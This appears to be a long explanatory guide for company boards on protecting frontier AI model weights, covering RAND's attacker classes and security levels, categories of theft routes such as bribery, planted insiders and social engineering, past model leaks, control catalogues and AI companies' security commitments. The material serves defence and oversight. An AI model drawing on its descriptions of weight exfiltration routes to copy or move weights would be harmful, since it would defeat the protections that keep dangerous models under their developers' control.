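# What company directors need to know to judge the security of AI model weights

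## What are model weights, and why must a board judge how well they are protected?

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training sets. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using enormous quantities of text, until the output becomes useful. The model's abilities depend on the final weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

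Model weights are stored as ordinary files. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a post on security plans by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes them as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight security most later work builds on, puts the weights of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) in the terabytes. A terabyte is roughly what a laptop's disk holds, so a leading model's weights would fit on a few disks in a rucksack. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

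### Where the weights sit

A company usually has several copies of a model's weights. The weights are first produced on a training cluster of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the company's training supercomputers and treats protecting the weights on them as a central purpose of their design. Researchers then load the weights into research systems to run experiments and build the next model. Those systems also hold unreleased weights, as Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* points out, so the most valuable copy may be one that no customer has used. Employees also use new models inside the company, and further copies run on the servers that answer the public's requests.

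AI companies rent many of these machines from cloud providers, whose engineers and technicians work close to the hardware. Some companies also place models abroad. Under its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI deploys models with partner governments, and it promises that nobody will get access to the models without its direct approval. A director should therefore expect the weights to be held in several places.

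Nearly all of the usefulness of model weights comes from being online, according to OpenAI, so a company can't lock them away as other industries do with their most sensitive data. To answer a question, a server must decrypt the weights and load them, and it must do so all day, for anyone with an account. Researchers need them loaded too. OpenAI contrasts this with two kinds of secret that can stay offline. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their master keys permanently offline and split them among several holders, and owners of cryptocurrency can keep their keys in "cold wallets" that never connect to the internet.

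A company can still cut some research machines off from the internet while its public service stays connected. This separation is usually called an "airgap", but OpenAI calls the term underspecified because even isolated machines need people and other machines to manage them. When a manager says that a system is air-gapped, the board can usefully ask what can still reach it.

### Why RAND singled out the weights

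An AI company's other secrets are its training data, source code, model architecture (the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights), and staff know-how. RAND gives two reasons for focusing on weights.

One reason a board must judge how well model weights are protected is their value to a thief. Weights capture the results of everything that went into training. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year) and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model without stealing it has to find the chips, data and expertise. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep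 secret than the weights, and possibly deducible from them. It put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). At that rate, one per cent of GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 100 billion words of output.

A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. When a company serves a model from its own machines, it can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. A stolen model keeps the training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals. We know this from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to these models or "monitor their usage",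 as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Bengio and colleagues expect similar risks from stolen weights, made worse because closed models are on average more capable and because a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressure that makes a developer careful.

RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. An engineer can memorise an architecture but not terabytes of weights, and most people who use a model at work never need to read the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and conversations, while a company can gather its weights on secured servers. A board therefore has reason to expect stronger protection for weights than for the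 company's other AI assets, and to give little credit to management's assurances about those assets if management cannot protect the weights.

A sceptical director might answer that the prize loses value quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year, so why spend heavily to guard something that competitors will soon give away? The point has some force for old models. It has much less for a new model with a dangerous capability, where that year is the time in which everyone else prepares, and a company that keeps training new models always has one in that position. (For a model whose weights the company has decided to publish, there is of course nothing left to keep secret.)

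### What happens after a leak

A company cannot disable a stolen copy of its model weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. The copy works without any further contact with the company.

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a language model called LLaMA and offered it to researchers approved case by case. Within weeks a user of the message board 4chan had posted it as a torrent, a download in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be filing takedown requests. At least one hosted copy went offline, but that made little difference because the link had spread quickly, and CyberScoop found the model easy to download through a variety of torrents.

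In January 2024, an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who tested it noticed how good it was. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The copy was quantised (compressed to run on weaker computers) and carried a watermark, a hidden mark of origin. A watermark may help to trace a leak, but it does not help to retrieve the file. Mensch did not demand a takedown and instead suggested that the poster might consider attribution.

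Both companies had chosen to give their weights to outsiders, and in Mistral's case, by Mensch's account, one of those outsiders passed them on. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well a frontier company guards a model it intends to keep private, and as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. The leaks do show that recovery fails even when the loss is public and the owner knows about it within days. A foreign intelligence service would have no reason to publish its copy, so the owner might never learn of the theft.

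For a board, this makes the risk different from most cyber risks. Much ordinary security spending goes on detecting intrusions and recovering from them by restoring systems, notifying customers and paying for the damage. With weights, detection helps only if it happens before the copying is finished. A data-centre connection of ten gigabits per second can move two terabytes in under half an hour.

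### The vocabulary of security

Directors will hear security staff use a fairly small set of terms, and most of them describe things familiar from guarding a building.

*Exfiltration* is copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission. An *attack vector* is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. RAND identified 38 of them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. The *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker could try to get in or get data out. Each extra copy of the weights, and each extra person with a login, adds to it. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it even if the organisation has been diligent about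 security.

An *insider* is someone who misuses legitimate access, whether by choice or because someone else forced or tricked them. Insiders can be employees, contractors or a cloud provider's technicians.

Against all this a company sets *security controls*, specific measures that make an attack less likely or less damaging. Three come up constantly in discussions of weights:

- *Multi-party authorisation* means that a sensitive action needs the approval of two or more people, as a safe-deposit box needs both the bank's key and the customer's.
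- An *output rate limit* caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Here the size of the files works for the defender. Answers to users are short pieces of text, so the cap can be tight, and at one gigabyte a day a thief would need more than five years to remove two terabytes.
- *Confidential computing* is hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing it. Ideally the weights would open only on particular authorised chips, and a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. When OpenAI described this in 2024, versions for AI chips were only just coming to market, and the company warned that the older versions for ordinary processors had had their share of flaws.

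Because any control can fail, security staff use *defence in depth*, which means protecting an asset with several independent layers so that one failure does not expose it. A bank, for example, has a guard, an alarm and a vault. The layers' independence is worth questioning closely, because three controls that the same administrator can disable amount to one.

Penetration tests and red-team exercises are easy to confuse. In a *penetration test*, authorised specialists try to break into a defined system and list its flaws. A *red team* imitates a real attacker trying to reach the weights, and may use any route the agreed rules allow. A clean penetration test of the customer website is almost no evidence that a determined group couldn't get the weights through a researcher's laptop.

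Calling model weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore sorts attacking operations into five classes of *operational capacity*, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). It also defines five *security levels* (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker that each can likely thwart. Companies make their public promises in a *frontier safety policy*, which ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires, including security. Every security programme leaves some *residual risk*, the danger that remains once all the planned controls are in place.

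### Why the question reaches the board

Most companies leave technical security to an executive, the *chief information security officer* (CISO), and for most assets this is sensible. Weights are a harder case, mainly because most of the harm from losing them can fall on people outside the company. A retailer that loses its customer records bears a good part of the loss itself, but if an AI company loses a model that can help to build a weapon or break into a power grid, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the company. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. RAND notes that when a company's responsibilities extend beyond its own finances, one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far outside the company.

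When RAND published an interim version of its study in 2023, its first author, Sella Nevo, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant importance for national security within two years. Politicians have also taken up the issue, and in the autumn of 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on attempts to steal their weights and on their defences. The Reuters journalist Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, quotes him as saying that no country's security had ever depended so heavily on the cyber defences of a handful of companies. Although he phrased it as a politician would, national security does depend on these companies' defences.

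Protecting weights takes money and time now. Bengio and colleagues judge that some improvements could come fairly quickly, while securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would likely take years. Strict controls also slow down researchers, who want quick access to the newest model. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the scale of the investment gives companies the wrong incentives. Even executives acting in good faith face this problem, because they answer for release dates and revenue, and quarterly results don't show the thefts that security prevented.

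Companies keep the details of their defences confidential, and RAND agrees that they cannot responsibly share much of that information, so outsiders are poorly placed to test a company's claims about its security. Directors can demand the details, but in practice they usually see only what management puts in the board papers, and the people who write those papers are reporting on their own work. A board that relies on those papers alone is not much better informed than the public.

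The CISO, rather than the board, should decide which controls the company needs, including encryption products, put them in place, watch for intrusions and respond to them, and say honestly what remains exposed. Directors should test the resulting security claim by asking which attackers management says it can stop, what evidence supports that, and whether anyone who does not report to management has looked at it.

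The board must also accept or refuse the residual risk. Suppose a CISO reports that the company could probably stop a criminal gang but not a leading intelligence service, and that closing the gap would take two years and slow research. The accuracy of that estimate is a technical question, but the board should decide whether the company goes on to train a more dangerous model during those two years. The CISO should not make that decision alone, and the chief executive should not make it by trimming the security budget.

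## What do the five security levels mean?

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one class of attacker, so SL3 is the protection that would likely defeat an OC3 operation. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system would need to reach it. People use "SL3" for both the protection and the list, but a company may have everything on the list and still lose its weights to a skilled criminal gang because someone configured one of the measures badly.

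### How RAND built the levels

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, the kind of company under study, and eight of those worked in security. The others were six information-security specialists from government, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The 14 company employees knew what was practical, but their involvement means that the lists partly reflect the industry's own view.

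The researchers first described the five classes of attacker and then collected ways of getting at the weights. The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- abusing stolen passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- going round that system altogether
- attacks peculiar to AI
- unusual routes to data and networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
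- the supply chain
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees

RAND listed an attack vector if there was evidence that it had worked in the real world, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that never became public. The 38 vectors range from ordinary ones, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, to a military takeover. Some cost less than one would guess. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

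The experts then helped score every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Tricking people into giving access (*social engineering*) scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for everyone from OC3 up. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for the three lowest classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The experts saw the tentative scores, objected where they disagreed, and argued further in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND describes the published figures as a rough centre of opinion, not a true average.

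The researchers used the scores to guide which security level each measure went in. A measure against a given attack vector belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Planting employees first scores above 1 at OC4, so defences against it start at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts to allow for defence in depth and interactions between measures, so the benchmarks can't be derived from the scores alone.

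Under this rule, RAND treats a score of 1 as infeasible, even though that score allows a success rate of up to one in five. The scores also assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to beat. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when more steps remain. The scores are useful for ranking dangers, but nobody should quote them in a board paper as the odds of losing the model.

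### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The last column below gives the number of attack vectors on which each class scores above 1 in RAND's score table.

| Class | Label | Comparable to | Budget, up to | Feasible vectors (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | $1,000 | 10 |
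| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | 15 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | $1 million | 29 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | 37 |
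| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | 38 |

(RAND's text says that eight vectors are out of reach for OC3 and below but open to states. Its table shows nine.)

The steps on this scale are very uneven, so treating SL3 as the halfway mark is misleading. An OC5 operation can spend a thousand times as much as an OC3 one and draws on access that a state has built up over decades.

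State attackers appear at two levels, OC4 and OC5. The same intelligence service runs OC4 operations routinely and OC5 operations against the few targets it wants most. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A manager who says the weights are "safe from states" has therefore not said whether that includes OC5 operations. State-backed attackers have legal cover and can intercept communications, and they may use burglars and recruiters of spies as well as hackers.

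OC3 covers both criminal syndicates, which have skill and money but start outside the company, and disgruntled researchers, who may have neither but already have a login. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures needed overlap only partly, so the SL3 benchmark includes both sets.

The labels are examples, so the definition takes precedence if the two conflict. A criminal gang with the resources of a hundred skilled people is an OC4 attacker whatever its motives, and an SL3 system is not designed to stop it.

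### What each level adds

A company can meet much of SL1 by buying modern cloud services and switching on their built-in protections. The benchmark includes multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), a log of who has used sensitive assets, best-effort encryption of the weights, and basic security training for new staff. RAND advises companies at this level not to build their own security products, because doing so is more likely to create new flaws than to fix old ones. It considers SL1 unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers.

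SL2 is meant to stop professional attackers who try many targets and move on from those that resist. The company now keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system. It logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and tracks copies across its network. Outside reviewers check its work. Most of this is ordinary good practice, but it is hard to apply everywhere without gaps. RAND particularly emphasizes gathering the copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many later protections depend on it.

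At SL3 the company has to assume that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a zero-day, an employee's account, or better knowledge of the system than the people who built it. The company therefore shrinks the attack surface. Authorised staff reach the weights only through a software interface that lets researchers experiment on a model but makes illicit copying harder. Sensitive access needs multi-party authorisation. The company also runs an insider-threat programme and gives its designs and code to an elite outside red team, which tests what an insider could do. It must have two independent layers of security. RAND extends the scrutiny of suppliers to include those that provide air conditioners.

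At SL4, the company stops trusting software at the critical points. Its attackers have large stocks of zero-days, so anything enforced only by a program may fail. Output rate limits must now be built into hardware, where a hacked administrator's account can't lift them. The company must also use confidential computing, keep unauthorised devices out of the area, and increase the number of independent security layers to four. Some measures go well beyond the IT department, such as vetting investors and giving the security team the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.

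SL5 would put the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody gets unsupervised access to the weights. Hardware and software come from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. There are eight independent layers of security. If a critical system breaks, engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix it, even if customers are waiting. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since argued that companies could use proven technology to build special-purpose sites for running models, under tight operating limits.

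### What directors are likely to misread

Each level's benchmark includes all the controls of the levels below it. A company with SL4 networks but SL2 staff vetting is at SL2 overall, because a thief will take the easiest route. According to RAND, spending more on defenses against hackers doesn't make up for gaps in physical or personnel security. A single forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights can let a thief bypass every other protection. RAND therefore generally advises companies to get one level working properly before they pay for the next, except for measures that take years and so have to start early.

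SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND says so in a note to the benchmark, and adds that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. So a CISO who truthfully reports SL2 has claimed nothing about the risk from the company's own staff. SL3 is meant to handle some insiders, such as an angry researcher or an engineer who takes a gang's bribe. It is not meant to handle someone whom a foreign intelligence service trained and steered into the job, since in RAND's scores only OC4 and OC5 attackers have a real chance of placing such a person.

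None of the five levels is defined as a guarantee. An SL1 or SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL2 or SL4 system likely thwarts only most of them. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since it says only that one "could plausibly" claim the system thwarts most top-priority operations. RAND attaches no percentage to "likely", so two honest security chiefs could have quite different numbers in mind.

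RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and says they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. An organisation might achieve the same protection with slightly different measures, so it could miss one item and still meet the level. But a company that misses many items probably doesn't meet it. Because each list is an estimated minimum, it is more useful for refuting a company's claim to have reached a level than for confirming it.

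The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting the bar slightly higher and others slightly lower. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, and others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Some called output rate limits incredibly useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and harmful.

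A board can therefore rely more on its CISO's opinion about whether the company meets SL2, which is close to a question of fact, than about whether its plans would achieve SL4. Well-informed people disagree about the latter, so a second opinion from someone who has dealt with state attackers is worth paying for. RAND also found more agreement about which measures belong on each level's list than about which of them matter most. So a chief executive who wants to save money by dropping the least important third of the SL4 measures can't rely on expert opinion to identify them.

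### One attempt and twenty attempts

RAND's scores describe a single operation. RAND notes that somebody is more likely to succeed eventually when many try.

Suppose that a company's defences leave any one operation a 5% chance of stealing the weights. (The figure is invented for the illustration.) Each attempt then fails with probability 0.95. If 20 attempts are independent of one another, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.36. The probability that at least one succeeds is

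1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

This company's CISO could truthfully say that the company would likely thwart any given attack, even though it would more likely than not lose the weights over 20 attempts. Cutting the chance of theft per attempt to 1% lowers the total chance to about 18%. To hold the total to 5%, the company would have to cut the chance per attempt to about one in 390.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help you predict the next, which is rarely true of real attacks. The 5% might be the chance that the company has one fatal flaw that any competent attacker would find. All 20 attempts would then succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds would still be 5%. The odds can also change between attempts, since an attacker who fails may come back better prepared, and a company that notices the attempt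 may fix the weakness.

The 64% figure is therefore not a forecast. But a board that hears "likely" should ask how many serious attempts management expects over the life of the model, and whether "likely" is still reassuring given that number.

### From levels to lists of controls

Much of the wording in the 2024 benchmarks is open to interpretation. For example, one SL4 measure is "increased guarding" compared with SL3, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a data centre has it. Since then, researchers have begun to turn the levels into lists of controls that someone can check one by one.

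RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, contains 262 security controls. The researchers adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 high-feasibility attack vectors, close to the 29 on which OC3 attackers score above 1 in the 2024 table. RAND designed them to be adopted step by step within six to 12 months. If management still describes SL3 as a distant goal, the board can use this estimate to ask why the company would need so much longer.

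Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started the same work for the highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written for the SL5 Task Force. The task force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include the CISO of OpenAI and the deputy CISO of Anthropic, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents. The draft divides its security architecture into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. The web edition, updated in June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families.

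SL5 is the heavier burden, despite its lower count (43 against 262). The draft covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. They plan to build the complete version on the American defence department's Impact Level 6, a demanding set of requirements.

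Like RAND's SL3 set, the SL5 draft starts from the NIST catalogue. It is an *overlay*, which keeps the original text of a control and adds guidance for a particular use. Many NIST controls leave details for the organisation to fill in. The one on dual authorisation, for instance, lets the organisation decide which commands need two people's approval. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues point to operations on protected models and on the encryption keys that guard them. They also require one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted of five tiers of staff. Another control permits only approved software to run. The SL5 guidance applies it strictly inside the *weight enclaves*, the isolated parts of the network where systems have direct access to the weights. It also bans interactive coding there, so programmers can't type commands in an enclave, and all code must first pass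 testing and be cryptographically signed. If every other protection fails, a physical cap still limits outgoing data.

A compliance report can mislead if it doesn't show how the company filled in the blanks. For example, a company may report the dual-authorisation control as "implemented" even though it filled in the blank with a few harmless commands and still lets a single administrator copy the weights. A board that receives a count of completed controls should ask to see how management filled in the blanks for the few controls that directly concern the weights.

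RAND's 2024 report covered only theft of the weights. The SL5 draft also covers research software, the data that goes into models, and model outputs, and it aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as copying. A company could therefore meet one definition of SL5 and not the other, and the same problem may arise at the lower levels as more groups write lists of requirements for them.

### Reading the sentence "we are at SL3"

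*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, describes the security of frontier AI companies as a group as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Directors will eventually see this claim or a looser version of it.

Taken literally, the sentence means that ten experienced professionals with several months, a million dollars and an established attack infrastructure would probably fail to steal the weights, and so would a senior researcher who tried to take them. Because the levels are cumulative, it also means that everything in SL1 and SL2 is in place and working.

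Someone who says a company is at SL3 may mean that the attackers SL3 describes would likely fail, which is what a director cares about. They could also mean that the company has the measures in the 2024 benchmark, or that it has adopted the 262 controls of 2026. Or they may mean that the security team read the definition and thought it a fair description of the company, which is the easiest claim to make.

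Saying "we" are at SL3 is also vague, because a level applies to a single system and a company keeps its weights in several. The public service may well be at SL3 while the research cluster, which holds the next model, is not. Levels can also differ by type of asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel scale for research know-how, and they think a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

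Words such as "broadly" and "equivalent" usually mean there are exceptions. These may be sensible, since RAND expects companies to adapt its lists. But a thief needs only one exception, so a board learns more from the list of exceptions than from the level. The date also matters, because a company that met SL3 in spring and opened a new data centre in summer may no longer meet it.

A CISO who tells the board only that the company is at "SL3" is not promising to keep out a capable intelligence service conducting ordinary operations, which belong to OC4. The CISO is being honest, but some directors will be reassured because they don't recognize the statement as a warning.

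A more useful statement, with invented details, would be: "At the end of June, all copies of the weights of our two newest models met the 2026 control set, except for nine controls in the research cluster, which we expect to finish by November. We think a criminal group or a lone employee would probably fail to steal the weights, and a foreign intelligence service would probably succeed." This statement is longer, but a board can test each part of it.

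### Should the levels be fixed at all?

General security frameworks have been moving away from levels. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies use, leaves each organisation to define its own requirements. That suits most businesses, but RAND sees a problem where the public shares the risk, because companies can define robust security in very different ways and outsiders cannot compare them. Narrower standards, such as those for industrial control systems and encryption hardware, can be more specific because the systems they cover have more in common. RAND's own levels are closer to these narrower standards.

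A fixed scale also gives governments a standard to enforce, or at least to recommend. RAND has since studied how compliance regimes get companies to adopt security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and no such regime can work without a standard. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST develop voluntary standards for frontier developers in three steps modelled on RAND's levels, and extends the idea from theft to tampering with the model. IFP, an American think tank, wants the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other public bodies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility. A shared scale makes this work easier because people already use "SL4" to refer to roughly the same attacker.

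RAND concedes the first objection, that a prescriptive list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses and towards the items on the list. This is a real danger in companies, where people work towards whatever their superiors measure. If a board ties the CISO's bonus to reaching SL3, the CISO has a reason to report that the company has reached it, even if it hasn't.

A more serious objection is that the lists go out of date. The 2024 scores estimate what attackers could do at the time, and RAND marked several vectors, including social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific attacks, as likely to change very rapidly. AI is now one cause of such change. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers in cyber capability. If so, a gang with a strong model could do work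 that once took a hundred specialists, which would make it an OC4 attacker by RAND's definitions. SL3 would then no longer keep out everyone directors think of as criminals, even though its definition had not changed.

On balance, the levels are worth having. Without them, a board gets adjectives like "industry-leading" and "robust", which nobody can check. The levels become outdated as attackers improve, and this is hard for directors to correct for, so management should have to say each year whether the attackers in each class have become more capable, as well as whether the company has completed more controls. Directors can correct for the scale's other weaknesses by asking about exceptions, dates and blanks.

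The scale alone doesn't determine which level a model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their version of the framework descriptive, and reduce it to the question of what an organisation would probably need to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. The company has to specify the asset and the adversary itself.

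## What have AI companies promised, and what does the law require?

Frontier AI companies say in their frontier safety policies how well they intend to protect their models, and governments have begun to require such policies.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eleven of the twelve include measures to protect model weights. (The exception is Naver, a South Korean company.)

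Most of these policies tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, so a company can truthfully promise very strong security for models it has not yet built while protecting its current models less strongly.

### Five companies' promises

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the main trigger for protections is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company will "maintain or improve" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for such models. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, and its security measures are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

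OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. For High models, OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" during development. A director can't tell from that wording which attackers the controls should stop.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", the abilities at which a model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its 2025 framework recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could help people do serious harm, such as by building weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a disgruntled engineer could still copy a model that helps with weapons even if its security met Google's recommendation.

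Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable any of a list of catastrophic scenarios. METR quotes the company as promising to stop development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it. In the meantime, Meta limits access to a small group of experts and protects the model from hacking and exfiltration, as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The phrase "commercially practicable" matters to a board because the people who judge what it covers also have a revenue target to meet.

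xAI relies more than most on numerical test scores. Its 2025 framework sets the goal of preventing a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's policy but none for halting development. Refusing to release a model does little against theft, because the weights exist, and somebody can copy them, as soon as training produces them.

The table shows these commitments together. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 policies.

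| Company | Trigger | Attackers covered | Attackers left out | RAND level the company names | Who decides that the standard is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training | Sophisticated non-state attackers | States that target the company; about ten non-state groups with state-like resources; insiders with access to systems that process the weights | None for itself; roughly SL4 for the whole industry at higher thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
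| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Standard not framed by attacker | Standard not framed by attacker | None | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Those at the recommended RAND level | Those above it | SL2 for misuse; SL3 or SL4 for AI research | The company |
| Meta | High or critical risk of enabling a catastrophic scenario | Standard not framed by attacker | Standard not framed by attacker | None | The company |
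| xAI | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | None | The company |

None of the five companies promises to keep today's models safe from a state that is targeting the company. Google DeepMind comes closest, but it only recommends SL4, and only for models that can automate AI research. Two of the five do not describe the attackers they plan to defend against, so their promises are the hardest to violate and the least informative.

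### Whom ASL-3 was meant to stop

Anthropic has published more about its standard than the others have, so it is possible to follow what happened to the promise over time.

The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was meant to stop politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the skill to build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws (zero-days). Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase the harm these attackers could already do.

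To meet the standard, the company had to satisfy four criteria:

- a documented account of the threats and the routes to the weights
- controls in line with recognised security frameworks, among them RAND's study and the NIST catalogue
- plans for audits, including tests by well-known independent red teams
- an explanation of how the same protection would hold on other companies' machines

Anthropic expected this to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related work. This is one of the few figures in these policies that a director could check in an afternoon.

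Anthropic put the ASL-3 standard into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but its policy required the standard because it could not rule this out. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a rule that only approved software could run on staff machines. It had also introduced "preliminary" output rate limits. It hoped these would eventually be low enough to make it very hard to steal a model before somebody noticed, which implies that they were not yet low enough in May 2025.

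### The change eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then the policy had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders whom a state had compromised. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic described this on its website as a minor revision to a footnote.

How much the change matters depends on the meaning of "sophisticated", which the footnote defines by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone inside who has standing access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers "basic" insider risk, meaning insiders who have no such access and can't request it.

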